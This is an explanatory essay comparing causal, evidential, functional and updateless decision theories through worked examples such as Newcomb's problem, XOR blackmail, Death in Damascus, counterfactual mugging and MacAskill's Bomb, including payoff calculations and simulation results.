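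A function is a mathematical object that several physical things can compute. Two working calculators both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a good predictor to such a pair. The predictor forecasts the agent's choice by modelling how she decides, so the forecast and the choice depend on the same function. Nobody yet has a general method for discovering such dependence, so the description of each example below has to include it.

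An FDT agent makes a decision in four steps:

1. She builds a model of her situation that includes a variable, F, for the output of her own decision function. Arrows run from F to whatever depends on it, which includes her act and any forecast based on a model of her.
2. She sets F to one of the available acts and recalculates everything downstream of it, leaving the rest of the model alone.
3. She works out the expected utility of the result.
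4. She repeats this for every other act and performs the one that scores highest.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the rule in the same form as CDT's:

CDT: U(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(act = *a*)) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

FDT: U(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(F = *a*)) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

Setting do(act = *a*) does not change the probabilities of states that the act cannot influence, so the CDT line is the earlier formula in different notation. If the agent has observed nothing informative before she chooses, CDT and FDT differ only in where she intervenes. They always agree if her act is the only thing that depends on F. All three theories agree when the act causes everything it is correlated with, as in most everyday choices.

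The agent's model has to contain a variable for the output of the calculation she is performing. She can include it without circularity because she needs only a name for the output, not its value, and because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build a structure that contains an accurate description of itself. She is asking what her current decision function should return, not what would happen if she swapped it for a better one.

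Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as the successor to timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, and as a generalisation of UDT, which Wei Dai proposed on a blog in 2009. In timeless decision theory, an agent already chose as if she were determining the output of the computation she carries out.

### Predictors and twins

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from F to the agent's act and to the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, setting F to "one-box" makes box B 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "two-box" makes it 99% likely to be empty. The two acts come out at $990,000 and $11,000, as they did for the EDT agent, and the FDT agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 as the EDT agent's value for one-boxing, but this is a slip, since they give her a 99% chance of a full box.)

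A natural objection is that an FDT agent can foresee her own choice. She knows that FDT agents take one box, so she is already 99% sure that the million is there and might as well take the other $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she evaluates two-boxing by imagining that her function returns "two-box", not by adding $1,000 to what she now expects. In the imagined scenario, the predictor probably foresaw her choice and left box B empty. She doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. Her beliefs about the physical world can be exactly those of a CDT agent, and the two disagree only about which imaginary scenarios to compare.

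The twin prisoner's dilemma works the same way. Both twins compute the same function, so setting F to "cooperate" makes both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and get $1,000 each. The FDT agent therefore cooperates. Against a stranger whose choice does not depend on her function, she holds the stranger's choice fixed and defects, as a CDT agent would.

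Most pairs of agents are only partly alike. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) considers two players whose decisions match 80% of the time. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator 1. Cooperating is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2, so an FDT agent still cooperates. It would defect if the match rate fell below 75%. This calculation assumes that a partial resemblance between two minds can be treated like a shared function, and Soares and Levinstein concede that nobody has worked out the account of similarity between functions that FDT needs.

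The same reasoning applies to groups. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who can each spend $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. If everyone knows that all ten follow CDT, nobody votes, unless they somehow started out convinced that the others would. FDT agents who know that they reason alike all vote, because each treats the ten decisions as varying together.

### What separates a lesion from a predictor

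The graph for the smoking lesion problem is different because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so no path leads from F to the cancer. Setting F to "smoke" or "abstain" does not change the agent's chance of cancer, and she smokes because she likes it.

The smoking lesion problem is awkward to state precisely. The lesion causes a taste for smoking, so people who have it want different things from people who don't, and in effect run a different decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the agent can't tell which function is hers. The decision function of someone who likes smoking controls her act only if she has the lesion, so her expected gain from returning "smoke" is $1,000 multiplied by the probability that she has it. This is positive, so she smokes, but she has to decide without knowing her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Eells that this is contrived,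 and they recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

They give another argument that lesions and predictors differ, which they credit to Yudkowsky's 2010 work. They imagine offering a CDT agent two ways to bind herself. The first would force her to take one box in Newcomb's problem, starting before the predictor studies her, and the second would force her not to smoke, starting before any cancer spreads. Citing the philosopher Simon Burgess, they say that she would eagerly accept the first and refuse the second. With a 99% accurate predictor, she expects $11,000 unbound and $990,000 bound, so she would pay up to $979,000 to be bound to one-box. She would pay nothing to be bound not to smoke, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without improving her chance of survival.

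Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to the decision. A causal theorist can agree, but only about offers made before the prediction. After it, a CDT agent would turn down both bindings because neither could benefit her. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle, in which someone earns a prize for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not she then drinks it. He argues that in both puzzles a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. The binding offers therefore show that a predictor differs from a lesion, but not that the difference still matters to the decision once the boxes are full.

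Soares and Levinstein also discuss a harder lesion case, from Joyce. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot and cares only about making her country better off. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and all of them miss; of those without it, 10% shoot and all of them hit. Hitting is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0.

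A function's output for given inputs cannot vary with the lesion, so if the lesion influences who shoots, it must sometimes bypass the function. Soares and Levinstein work out a version in which some people automatically shoot or refrain, and the rest do what FDT recommends. For the rest, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so they should shoot. In Joyce's population, however, two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, and shooters average about −17. Soares and Levinstein accept that those who shoot may fare worse than those who don't, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control.

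Lewis said much the same in defense of two-boxers. FDT's proponents therefore can't prove that an act is foolish by showing that people who perform it earn less on average. They must also claim that a prediction depends on the agent's decision function and a lesion does not.

Some problems don't make clear whether a trait depends on the agent's decision function. In one devised by the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. If being a psychopath consists in what a person would do in various circumstances, it depends on her decision function, and an FDT agent refrains because pressing would make her a psychopath. If it is a condition that only makes people more likely to press, it resembles Joyce's lesion, and Soares and Levinstein allow that one could also model the problem this way.

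### XOR blackmail

To argue against EDT without the defects of the smoking lesion, Yudkowsky and Soares use a case from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay if she received a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and the agent would pay, or the house has termites and the agent would refuse. (Logicians call "exactly one of the two" XOR.) The letter explains all this. Suppose the predictor never errs, and let *p* be the probability of termites before any letter comes.

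| | Termites (probability *p*) | No termites (probability 1 − *p*) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 |
| Someone who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | *p* × $1,000,000 |

On average, payers lose (1 − *p*) × $1,000 more than refusers. If one house in a hundred has termites, payers lose $10,990, compared with $10,000 for refusers.

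An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because the house is then certainly sound and she loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, it certainly has termites. A CDT agent refuses, because paying cannot affect the termites. An FDT agent also refuses. She chooses what her decision function outputs when she receives the letter, without conditioning on having received it. Choosing "pay" would change when the letter is sent but leave the chance of termites at *p*.

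The EDT agent pays even if she knows her own desires perfectly and knows that she is about to pay, so the tickle defence doesn't help her. She refuses only if she is certain from the start that she will refuse, because she then cannot condition on paying. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Joyce for the point that a theory is in trouble if it gives good results only when someone else has worked out the best act and persuaded the agent in advance that she will choose it.

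An evidentialist can reply that among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. This is true, but only because the predictor sends the letter to payers whose houses have no termites and to refusers whose houses do. By Sjölander's measure, teaching the whole population to refuse would not change which houses have termites, and would save an average of (1 − *p*) × $1,000 per person. The case is stronger than the smoking lesion because it makes sense even in a population of only EDT agents, all of whom the predictor can exploit.

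An EDT agent's beliefs about herself can also lead her to a worse choice when there is no predictor. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, she may take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she needs a $1,000 check-up. If she believes that she nearly always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has struck her and that she will end up $900 worse off. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief. If she believed that she nearly always takes the $100, she would take the $100 for the same reason. CDT and FDT agents take the $100 whatever they believe about their habits.

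### Death in Damascus

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay the blackmailer, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The FDT agent says that if she had been going to pay and the house had termites, no letter would have come. The CDT agent says that she would have received the same letter and the house would still have had termites, which implies that a predictor who never errs would have erred. This does no harm in the blackmail case, but it does in a problem that Gibbard and Harper made well known.

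A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him that he will come for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book, which was written in advance using a perfect prediction of where each person will be. The man will die if he and Death are in the same city tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values his life at $1,000,000.

Let *q* be his probability that he will stay. Death predicts him perfectly, so *q* is also his probability that Death will be in Damascus. By CDT's formula,

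U(stay) = (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000

U(flee) = *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

If he is 90% sure that he will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so he should flee. But once he expects to flee, he should expect Death in Aleppo, and then staying looks better. The two values are equal only when

*q* = 1/2 + 1,000/2,000,000 = 50.05%.

Joyce's procedure gives CDT a stable answer here by having the man reconsider until the options look equally good. Each calculation is evidence about what he will do, and therefore about where Death is, so he keeps updating until he is 50.05% confident that he will stay. According to Soares and Levinstein, Joyce then permits either act, while Frank Arntzenius, who holds a similar view, thinks CDT settles only what the man should believe.

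Soares and Levinstein then assume that he picks a city with a mental coin weighted to match his beliefs. He would flee 49.95% of the time, and because Death can predict the coin too, he would waste $499.50 on average. An FDT agent stays because, in her model, the appointment depends on F, so she would die in either city and staying saves the fare. An EDT agent also stays. The objection to Joyce is limited, though, because Joyce also allows the man to stay. CDT's only fault here is that it fails to rule out a pointless journey.

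Ahmed found a variation in which CDT forbids the sensible act. Fleeing is now free, life is worth $1,000, and a stranger offers the man a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether he will buy the coin but not how it will land. He survives half the time if he buys it and lets it choose the city, but dies for certain if he doesn't.

A CDT agent declines the coin. If *r* is his probability that Death is in Damascus, he values staying at (1 − *r*) × $1,000 and fleeing at *r* × $1,000. At least one of these is $500 or more. Letting the coin decide is worth only $499 whatever *r* is, because the coin costs $1. He knows that he will die without the coin, but he chooses by imagining each act with Death's location held fixed, and on that assumption a free guess is as good as a random one.

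Ahmed offers this as a counterexample to CDT, and the man's refusal is hard to defend. A causal theorist can point out that one of the two cities is safe and costs nothing to reach, but Death has foreseen every method the man has for picking it. Soares and Levinstein allow that some revised version of CDT might tell him to buy the coin, so they add a case that is a problem for every standard version. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), the published version of their paper, describes it as a case in which the best act is causally dominated.

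The man may now stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Surviving is worth $1,000 to him. If he dies on Olympus, he talks with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to him, so dying there gives him a net gain of $500.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
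| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing pays less than either alternative. A CDT agent therefore never climbs, and he dies in one of the cities with nothing. FDT and EDT agents climb and get $500.

### Whether dominance favours the causal theorist

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that dominance cannot decide between theories, because each way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance. The causal version changes the act and holds fixed whatever the act does not cause, while theirs changes the output of the decision function and holds fixed the dependencies between things. In Newcomb's problem, their version keeps the forecast nearly always matching the choice, so switching from one box to two loses money. They compare the causal version to imagining that a working calculator displays 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum remains 7,336.

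They say that even EDT has a kind of dominance, by which abstaining dominates smoking. This stretches the meaning of "dominance", because EDT's version holds no state fixed and means only that one act has the higher conditional expectation.

If they are right, dominance is not independent proof that two-boxing is correct, but the fact that FDT agents avoid acts that are dominated by FDT's own standard isn't evidence for FDT either. Causal theorists also have an argument that doesn't rely on a definition of dominance. The boxes are already full or empty, and an onlooker who could see inside and wished the agent well would hope that she takes both, whatever he saw, because she would get $1,000 more. Similarly, on Olympus, anyone who knew Death's location could name a better place to go.

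Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the onlooker's advice is no use to an agent if the predictor has already taken her response to it into account. They also point out that both sides imagine impossible things. Suppose the agent is deterministic, the predictor is perfect, and the agent in fact takes both boxes. A world where she takes only one and the prediction stays the same is no more possible than a world where her decision function returns a different output. This removes one reason to think causal comparisons more respectable than theirs, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer theirs. For that, they appeal to how much utility each theory's followers achieve, which won't persuade a causal theorist who rejects premise 3 of the argument from winning.

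### A contest between the theories

Topper tested the claim about utility by making decision theories compete in a simulated population. In his main experiment, 10,000 agents met in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 1, 10 and 4. A third of the initial population always defected, a third always cooperated and a third followed FDT. The defectors stood in for CDT agents, who always defect in a single-round game. Before choosing, each player received a signal about the opponent's type that was right 90% of the time.

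With these numbers, an FDT agent cooperates when the signal indicates another FDT agent and defects otherwise. Topper calculated that in the first generation FDT agents would average 6.8 a game, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. After every 100 rounds, the program copied 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, and removed 1%, favouring low earners. It also assigned 0.1% a new type at random. FDT agents came to dominate the population.

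He then varied the conditions. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents found cooperation too risky, always defected, and spread no faster than the defectors. They began to outcompete the defectors at about 65%. They also did well in six runs with random payoffs, and they took over even when defectors began with a large majority. Overcoming that majority depended on mutation. Without it, the defectors kept their lead of about nine to one because the FDT agents rarely met each other.

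In a second game, a predictor offered each agent two transparent boxes. One held the smaller prize, and the other held the larger prize only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the smaller one behind. When the predictor was 99% accurate and the prizes were 10,000 and 1,000, FDT agents took over within 100 generations. When Topper drew the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly dominated in three of six runs. FDT agents have no advantage over CDT agents in this game when the predictor is too inaccurate or the prizes are too close in size, because both kinds of agent then take both boxes.

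The third game is less convincing. Everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100, and those closest to two-thirds of the average earn the most. With equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, the FDT agents guessed 21.05, exactly two-thirds of the average, and the CDT agents guessed 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper had programmed his CDT agents to ignore one another when estimating the average, and he admits that this makes them rather shallow.

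CDT does not require such ignorance. A CDT agent denies that her guess causes the others' guesses, but she may still know that they think as she does and use that to predict their guesses. In a crowd of 10,000, her guess hardly moves the average. If the CDT agents had predicted each other correctly, both groups would have guessed 20 and earned the same.

The prisoner's dilemma runs don't have this flaw, since a CDT agent would defect however well she understood her opponent. They show that agents who can partly recognise their own type gain by cooperating with it. But the rule "cooperate with anyone who seems to be my type" would have made the same moves at 90% accuracy and earned the same payoffs, without any reasoning about decision functions.

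Topper also left out EDT, citing its problems and its unpopularity. An EDT agent who received a reliable signal that she was facing another EDT agent would treat her own cooperation as evidence of her opponent's, so she would cooperate too. His prisoner's dilemma therefore shows FDT doing better than CDT but doesn't test it against EDT, which FDT is also meant to replace.

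## Choosing a policy before observing

The FDT agent in the XOR blackmail case refused to pay because she chose her response to the letter without first conditioning on its arrival. Ordinarily, someone who learns a fact should revise her beliefs and then choose the act that is best by the revised beliefs, as CDT and EDT agents do. In some predictor problems, however, what an agent sees depends on what she would do after seeing it, and agents who choose in the ordinary way can foresee that they will do badly. UDT is meant to prevent this. A UDT agent uses the beliefs she had before observing anything to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation.

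### Parfit's hitchhiker

The simplest problem of this kind comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal after they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her life at the equivalent of $1,000,000.

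A CDT agent who reaches the city doesn't pay, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An EDT agent doesn't pay either. In the desert, being someone who would pay was strongly correlated with getting a ride, but once she conditions on being in the city, she is certain that she got the ride whether or not she pays. Paying is then evidence only that she will be $1,000 poorer. Both agents can work this out while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

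Someone who would pay gets the ride 99% of the time and loses, on average,

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

Someone who wouldn't pay gets the ride 1% of the time and loses, on average,

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

Once in the city, the CDT and EDT agents correctly calculate that keeping the money is better, given their beliefs. They do badly because they no longer give any weight to being left in the desert, even though the driver decided whether to leave them there by predicting this choice.

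### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real* introduced a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what is in them before choosing. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she expects that the agent would take box B alone if it saw that both boxes were full.

CDT and EDT agents take both boxes whatever they see. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz agrees that this is the rational choice, since it always yields $1,000 more than taking one box. He also grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while most of those who take both leave with $1,000.

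A policy for this problem has to cover two observations, a full box B and an empty one, so there are four policies. With a 99% accurate predictor, they earn the following amounts on average.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 |

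Consider an agent who takes both boxes whenever box B is empty. If her policy is to take only box B when it is full, the predictor foresees this 99% of the time and fills the box. The other 1% of the time, the agent finds it empty and takes the $1,000 from box A. Her average is

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

If her policy is to take both boxes when box B is full, she finds it full only when the predictor makes a mistake, and her average is

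0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An FDT agent who sees a full box also leaves the $1,000 behind. She reasons as she did in the ordinary problem, but now imagines her decision function returning "take both" for the observation "full". In the scenario she imagines, the box would probably be empty, even though she can see the million in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that this problem is equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. We can confirm this by subtracting $1,001,000 from every payoff, which can't change which policy is best. Taking only box B when it is full then loses $1,000, taking both boxes when B is full loses nothing, and taking both when B is empty loses $1,000,000. These are the hitchhiker's losses for paying, for riding without paying and for dying.

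Many people would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the way the stories are told explains the difference. The money is vivid when people choose boxes, whereas death in the desert is vivid when they decide whether to pay the driver, and refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved their life. If people pay out of gratitude, their willingness to pay is weak support for choosing by policy. A CDT agent would also pay if it cared more about not betraying the driver than about keeping $1,000. The hitchhiker problem therefore tests the theories only if the agent has no such feelings.

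### Updateless decision theory as an algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the August 2009 blog post that introduced UDT, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code and an input containing all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output. Dai treats the universe as a program that runs the algorithm somewhere inside it. Choosing an output then has consequences wherever the universe runs the algorithm on that input, and wherever it runs a different algorithm that must return the same answer.

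A UDT agent in the later, improved form decides as follows:

1. She lists every policy, meaning every way of assigning acts to possible observations.
2. For each policy, she uses her prior beliefs to work out how likely each possible history of the world would be if she carried out that policy.
3. She calculates the policy's expected utility and selects the policy that scores highest.
4. When she observes something, she looks up the act that the selected policy assigns to it and performs that act.

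A short formal statement by McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the score of a policy *f* as

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*), summed over all possible histories *E*,

where U(*E*) is the utility of a history and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability that it would occur if the agent carried out *f*. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works. The best policy, *f*\*, does not depend on what she observes, so she only has to find it once. On observing *x*, she performs *f*\*(*x*).

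This procedure defines the right answer, but nobody could follow it literally. Even two acts and 20 possible observations give more than a million policies. Dai says he describes a brute-force search only for simplicity.

The name "updateless" suggests someone who ignores evidence, but in most situations a UDT agent acts just as if she had updated. Suppose that what she does on observing *x* affects only those histories in which she does observe *x*. That act then contributes to her policy's score the sum of P(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) over the states in which she observes *x*. We can rewrite this as

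P(*x*) × Σ P(*s* | *x*) × *u*(*a*, *s*).

The factor P(*x*) is the same for every act, so the best act is the one with the highest expected utility under her updated beliefs. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and her score depends on the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that appears. Her best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent who updated after every draw would state the same probabilities.

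UDT differs from ordinary updating only when the agent's response to one observation affects histories in which she observes something else. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a policy of taking both boxes if box B is full makes it likely that she will see an empty box B. UDT therefore considers the histories in which box B is empty when choosing her response to a full one, but an agent who has updated on seeing a full box gives those histories no weight.

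### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai's original algorithm, now called UDT1, chose an output for each input separately instead of comparing whole policies. On receiving an input, the agent used her prior beliefs to estimate what would follow from each possible output for that input, and returned the best one. This is enough for the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes, because the prediction in each depends on the agent's response to only one observation. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai published a correction in February 2010, describing the fault as a bug in the post's title.

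The bug appears when an agent has been copied and her copies have to act differently. Suppose one copy learns that she is number 1 and the other learns that she is number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

The first copy has to estimate what the second will do if she chooses A. If she thinks the second will match her, A and B both look worth nothing. If she thinks the second will do the opposite, both look worth $10. Either way the options are tied, and the second copy finds the same tie. If they both break ties alphabetically, they both choose A and get nothing. UDT1 can't prevent this, because no estimate about the other copy gives either of them a reason to prefer one letter.

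In the corrected version, UDT1.1, each copy compares the four possible policies.

| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies are tied for best, but the tie now does no harm. Both copies run the same calculation, which doesn't use their numbers, so they break the tie the same way and select the same policy. If that policy is "A for number 1, B for number 2", each copy looks up her own number and they choose different letters.

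UDT1 can also go wrong when the agent's responses have to match. Suppose someone shows her the result of a coin toss and offers her $10 or $20, but pays only if she would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If she expects that she would have taken $10, she may take $10 now to match. An agent who compares all four policies sees that taking $20 either way is the best, and does so.

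Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent also chooses a whole policy. They use single acts in their paper to keep the explanation simple, and as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. Dai proposed another version, UDT2, in 2011, but UDT1.1 is enough for the remaining problems here.

### Counterfactual mugging

In the hitchhiker problem, an agent who pays has at least been rescued. In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov devised a problem in which the agent pays and gets nothing in return. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor explains the setup and asks for the money.

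CDT and EDT agents refuse. The coin has landed, the $10,000 is out of reach, and paying just costs $100. A UDT agent pays. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes the problem as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If the prediction is always right, the two policies have these results:

| Policy on heads | Money after heads | Money after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
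| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more on average than a policy of refusing. Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is not very accurate. If she is right with probability R about payers and refusers alike, paying gains an average of (2R − 1) × $10,000 more than refusing on tails and costs $100 on heads. Paying is therefore better when 2R − 1 > 0.01, or R > 50.5%. This is Lewis's threshold for Newcomb's problem when the small prize is a hundredth of the large one.

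According to *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), the agent's decision logically affects a heads universe and a tails universe of equal weight, so she wins more overall by agreeing to pay. Learning which universe she is in doesn't change the calculation. This explanation accurately describes what a UDT agent does, but if someone thinks that only her own universe matters once she knows which one she is in, it gives her no reason to pay.

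Payers clearly do better on average across everyone who faces the problem, because about half of them see tails and collect $10,000. Sjölander's policy-maker would therefore teach people to pay. But among the people whose coin landed heads, refusers are all $100 richer than payers, and each person knows this when she chooses. This makes counterfactual mugging a purer test of UDT than the hitchhiker or the transparent boxes. An agent who pays the driver knows that her policy saved her life, but someone who pays the mugger already knows she won't get the $10,000.

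### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case in which a policy protects an agent from a threat. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. Since she doesn't want to incriminate herself, she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent receives a letter saying that the program is running.

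Paying does stop the program here, whereas in XOR blackmail it had no effect on the termites. CDT and EDT agents therefore both pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this and safely threaten them.

An FDT or UDT agent compares policies. If she would pay, she always receives the threat and loses $1,000. If she would refuse, she receives it only when the blackmailer wrongly expects her to pay. Let *e* be the probability of that mistake. A policy of refusing costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is better when

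*e* < 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example on each side of this threshold. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, and the agent refuses. She does so even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. They say she would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They must mean 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

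*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an earlier version of the case with different stakes. An AI has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly threatens it with a computer virus that would crash the market. The crash would cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each, and the AI can prevent it by paying $100 million. If the loss were exactly $150 million, a policy of refusing would be better even against a rather bad predictor, as long as the researcher mistakenly released the virus on fewer than two-thirds of refusers.

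Both cases depend on the blackmailer being deterred when she predicts refusal. If she ran the program regardless of what she expected, *e* would be 1 for refusers, and a UDT agent would pay. Refusing is therefore the better policy only when refusers receive sufficiently fewer threats than payers do.

### The arguments from precommitment and from the value of information

Yudkowsky and Soares give two arguments for leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem. The first concerns precommitment, or binding oneself in advance. CDT and EDT agents who knew they were going to face the problem would both bind themselves to take only the full box if they saw one. With a 99% accurate predictor, each would pay up to $979,010 to do so, the difference between an expected $990,010 with binding and $11,000 without it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an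 act, it must also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Actually binding oneself takes foresight and can cost money, but an agent who simply does what she would have bound herself to do gets the same benefit without needing foresight or paying anything.

Some causal theorists reject the inference because they think binding oneself helps only before the prediction, as with the binding offers in the ordinary Newcomb problem. On this view, rational people may have good reason to prevent themselves from making what will later be the rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares name Burgess and Joyce among those who accept that rationality can be inconsistent over time in this way.

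Because of this inconsistency, a CDT agent who could rewrite her own decision procedure would make herself take one box in any future problem where the predictor had not yet scanned her, but leave herself free to take both boxes where it already had. If she rewrote herself at noon, she would treat a predictor who scanned her at 11:59 differently from one who scanned her at 12:01, though the boxes and the predictor's accuracy might be identical. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the correct theory of rational choice should not advise people to stop using it. A causal theorist can answer that the timing matters because only the later scan can be affected by the rewrite.

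The second argument concerns the value of information. Economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off, because she can always ignore it. An EDT agent breaks this rule in the transparent Newcomb problem, as Wells's EDT agents do when they pay not to look inside the opaque box. If the predictor foresees the choice she will face, blindfolded or not, she expects $11,000 when she can see the boxes' contents and $990,000 when she is blindfolded, so she would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold.

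A UDT agent gains nothing from the blindfold. Anything she could do without looking, she can also do after looking, by following a policy that assigns the same act to every observation. Looking only adds to the policies she can choose from, so the best of them can't be worse than before. This holds as long as others respond to her policy and not to whether she looks. If a predictor left box B empty for anyone without a blindfold, everyone, including a UDT agent, would lose money by looking.

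This second argument is less effective against CDT. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, a CDT agent would take both with or without a blindfold, so she wouldn't pay to avoid looking. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that neither argument succeeds by itself. They would endorse binding or blinding oneself if that were the way to get the most utility, and they say both arguments have force because FDT agents earn more. Both arguments therefore depend on the argument from winning, which causal theorists already reject.

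### MacAskill's Bomb

MacAskill uses a much more disturbing case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict her choice. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left. If it took Left, the predictor put nothing there. The predictor erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that it expected the agent to take Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict her actions again.

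CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. The FDT agent takes the bomb, and so does a UDT agent who agrees that this is the better policy. To see why it may be better, let D be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. Someone whose policy is to take Left even if she sees a bomb there will see one only when the predictor errs, so her average loss is D/10²⁴. Someone who would take Right pays $100 almost every time. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless D is greater than about $10²⁶. If the agent values her life at a billion dollars, that policy costs her a millionth of a billionth of a dollar on average.

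This calculation assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb in Left. Dai pointed out in a comment on MacAskill's essay that the description leaves this unclear. If the simulation saw an empty box, it took Left for free, and a real agent who sees a bomb is facing one of the predictor's rare mistakes. Her response to the bomb then doesn't affect the prediction, so UDT agents take Right like everyone else. Bomb is a counterexample only if the predictor based its prediction on what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

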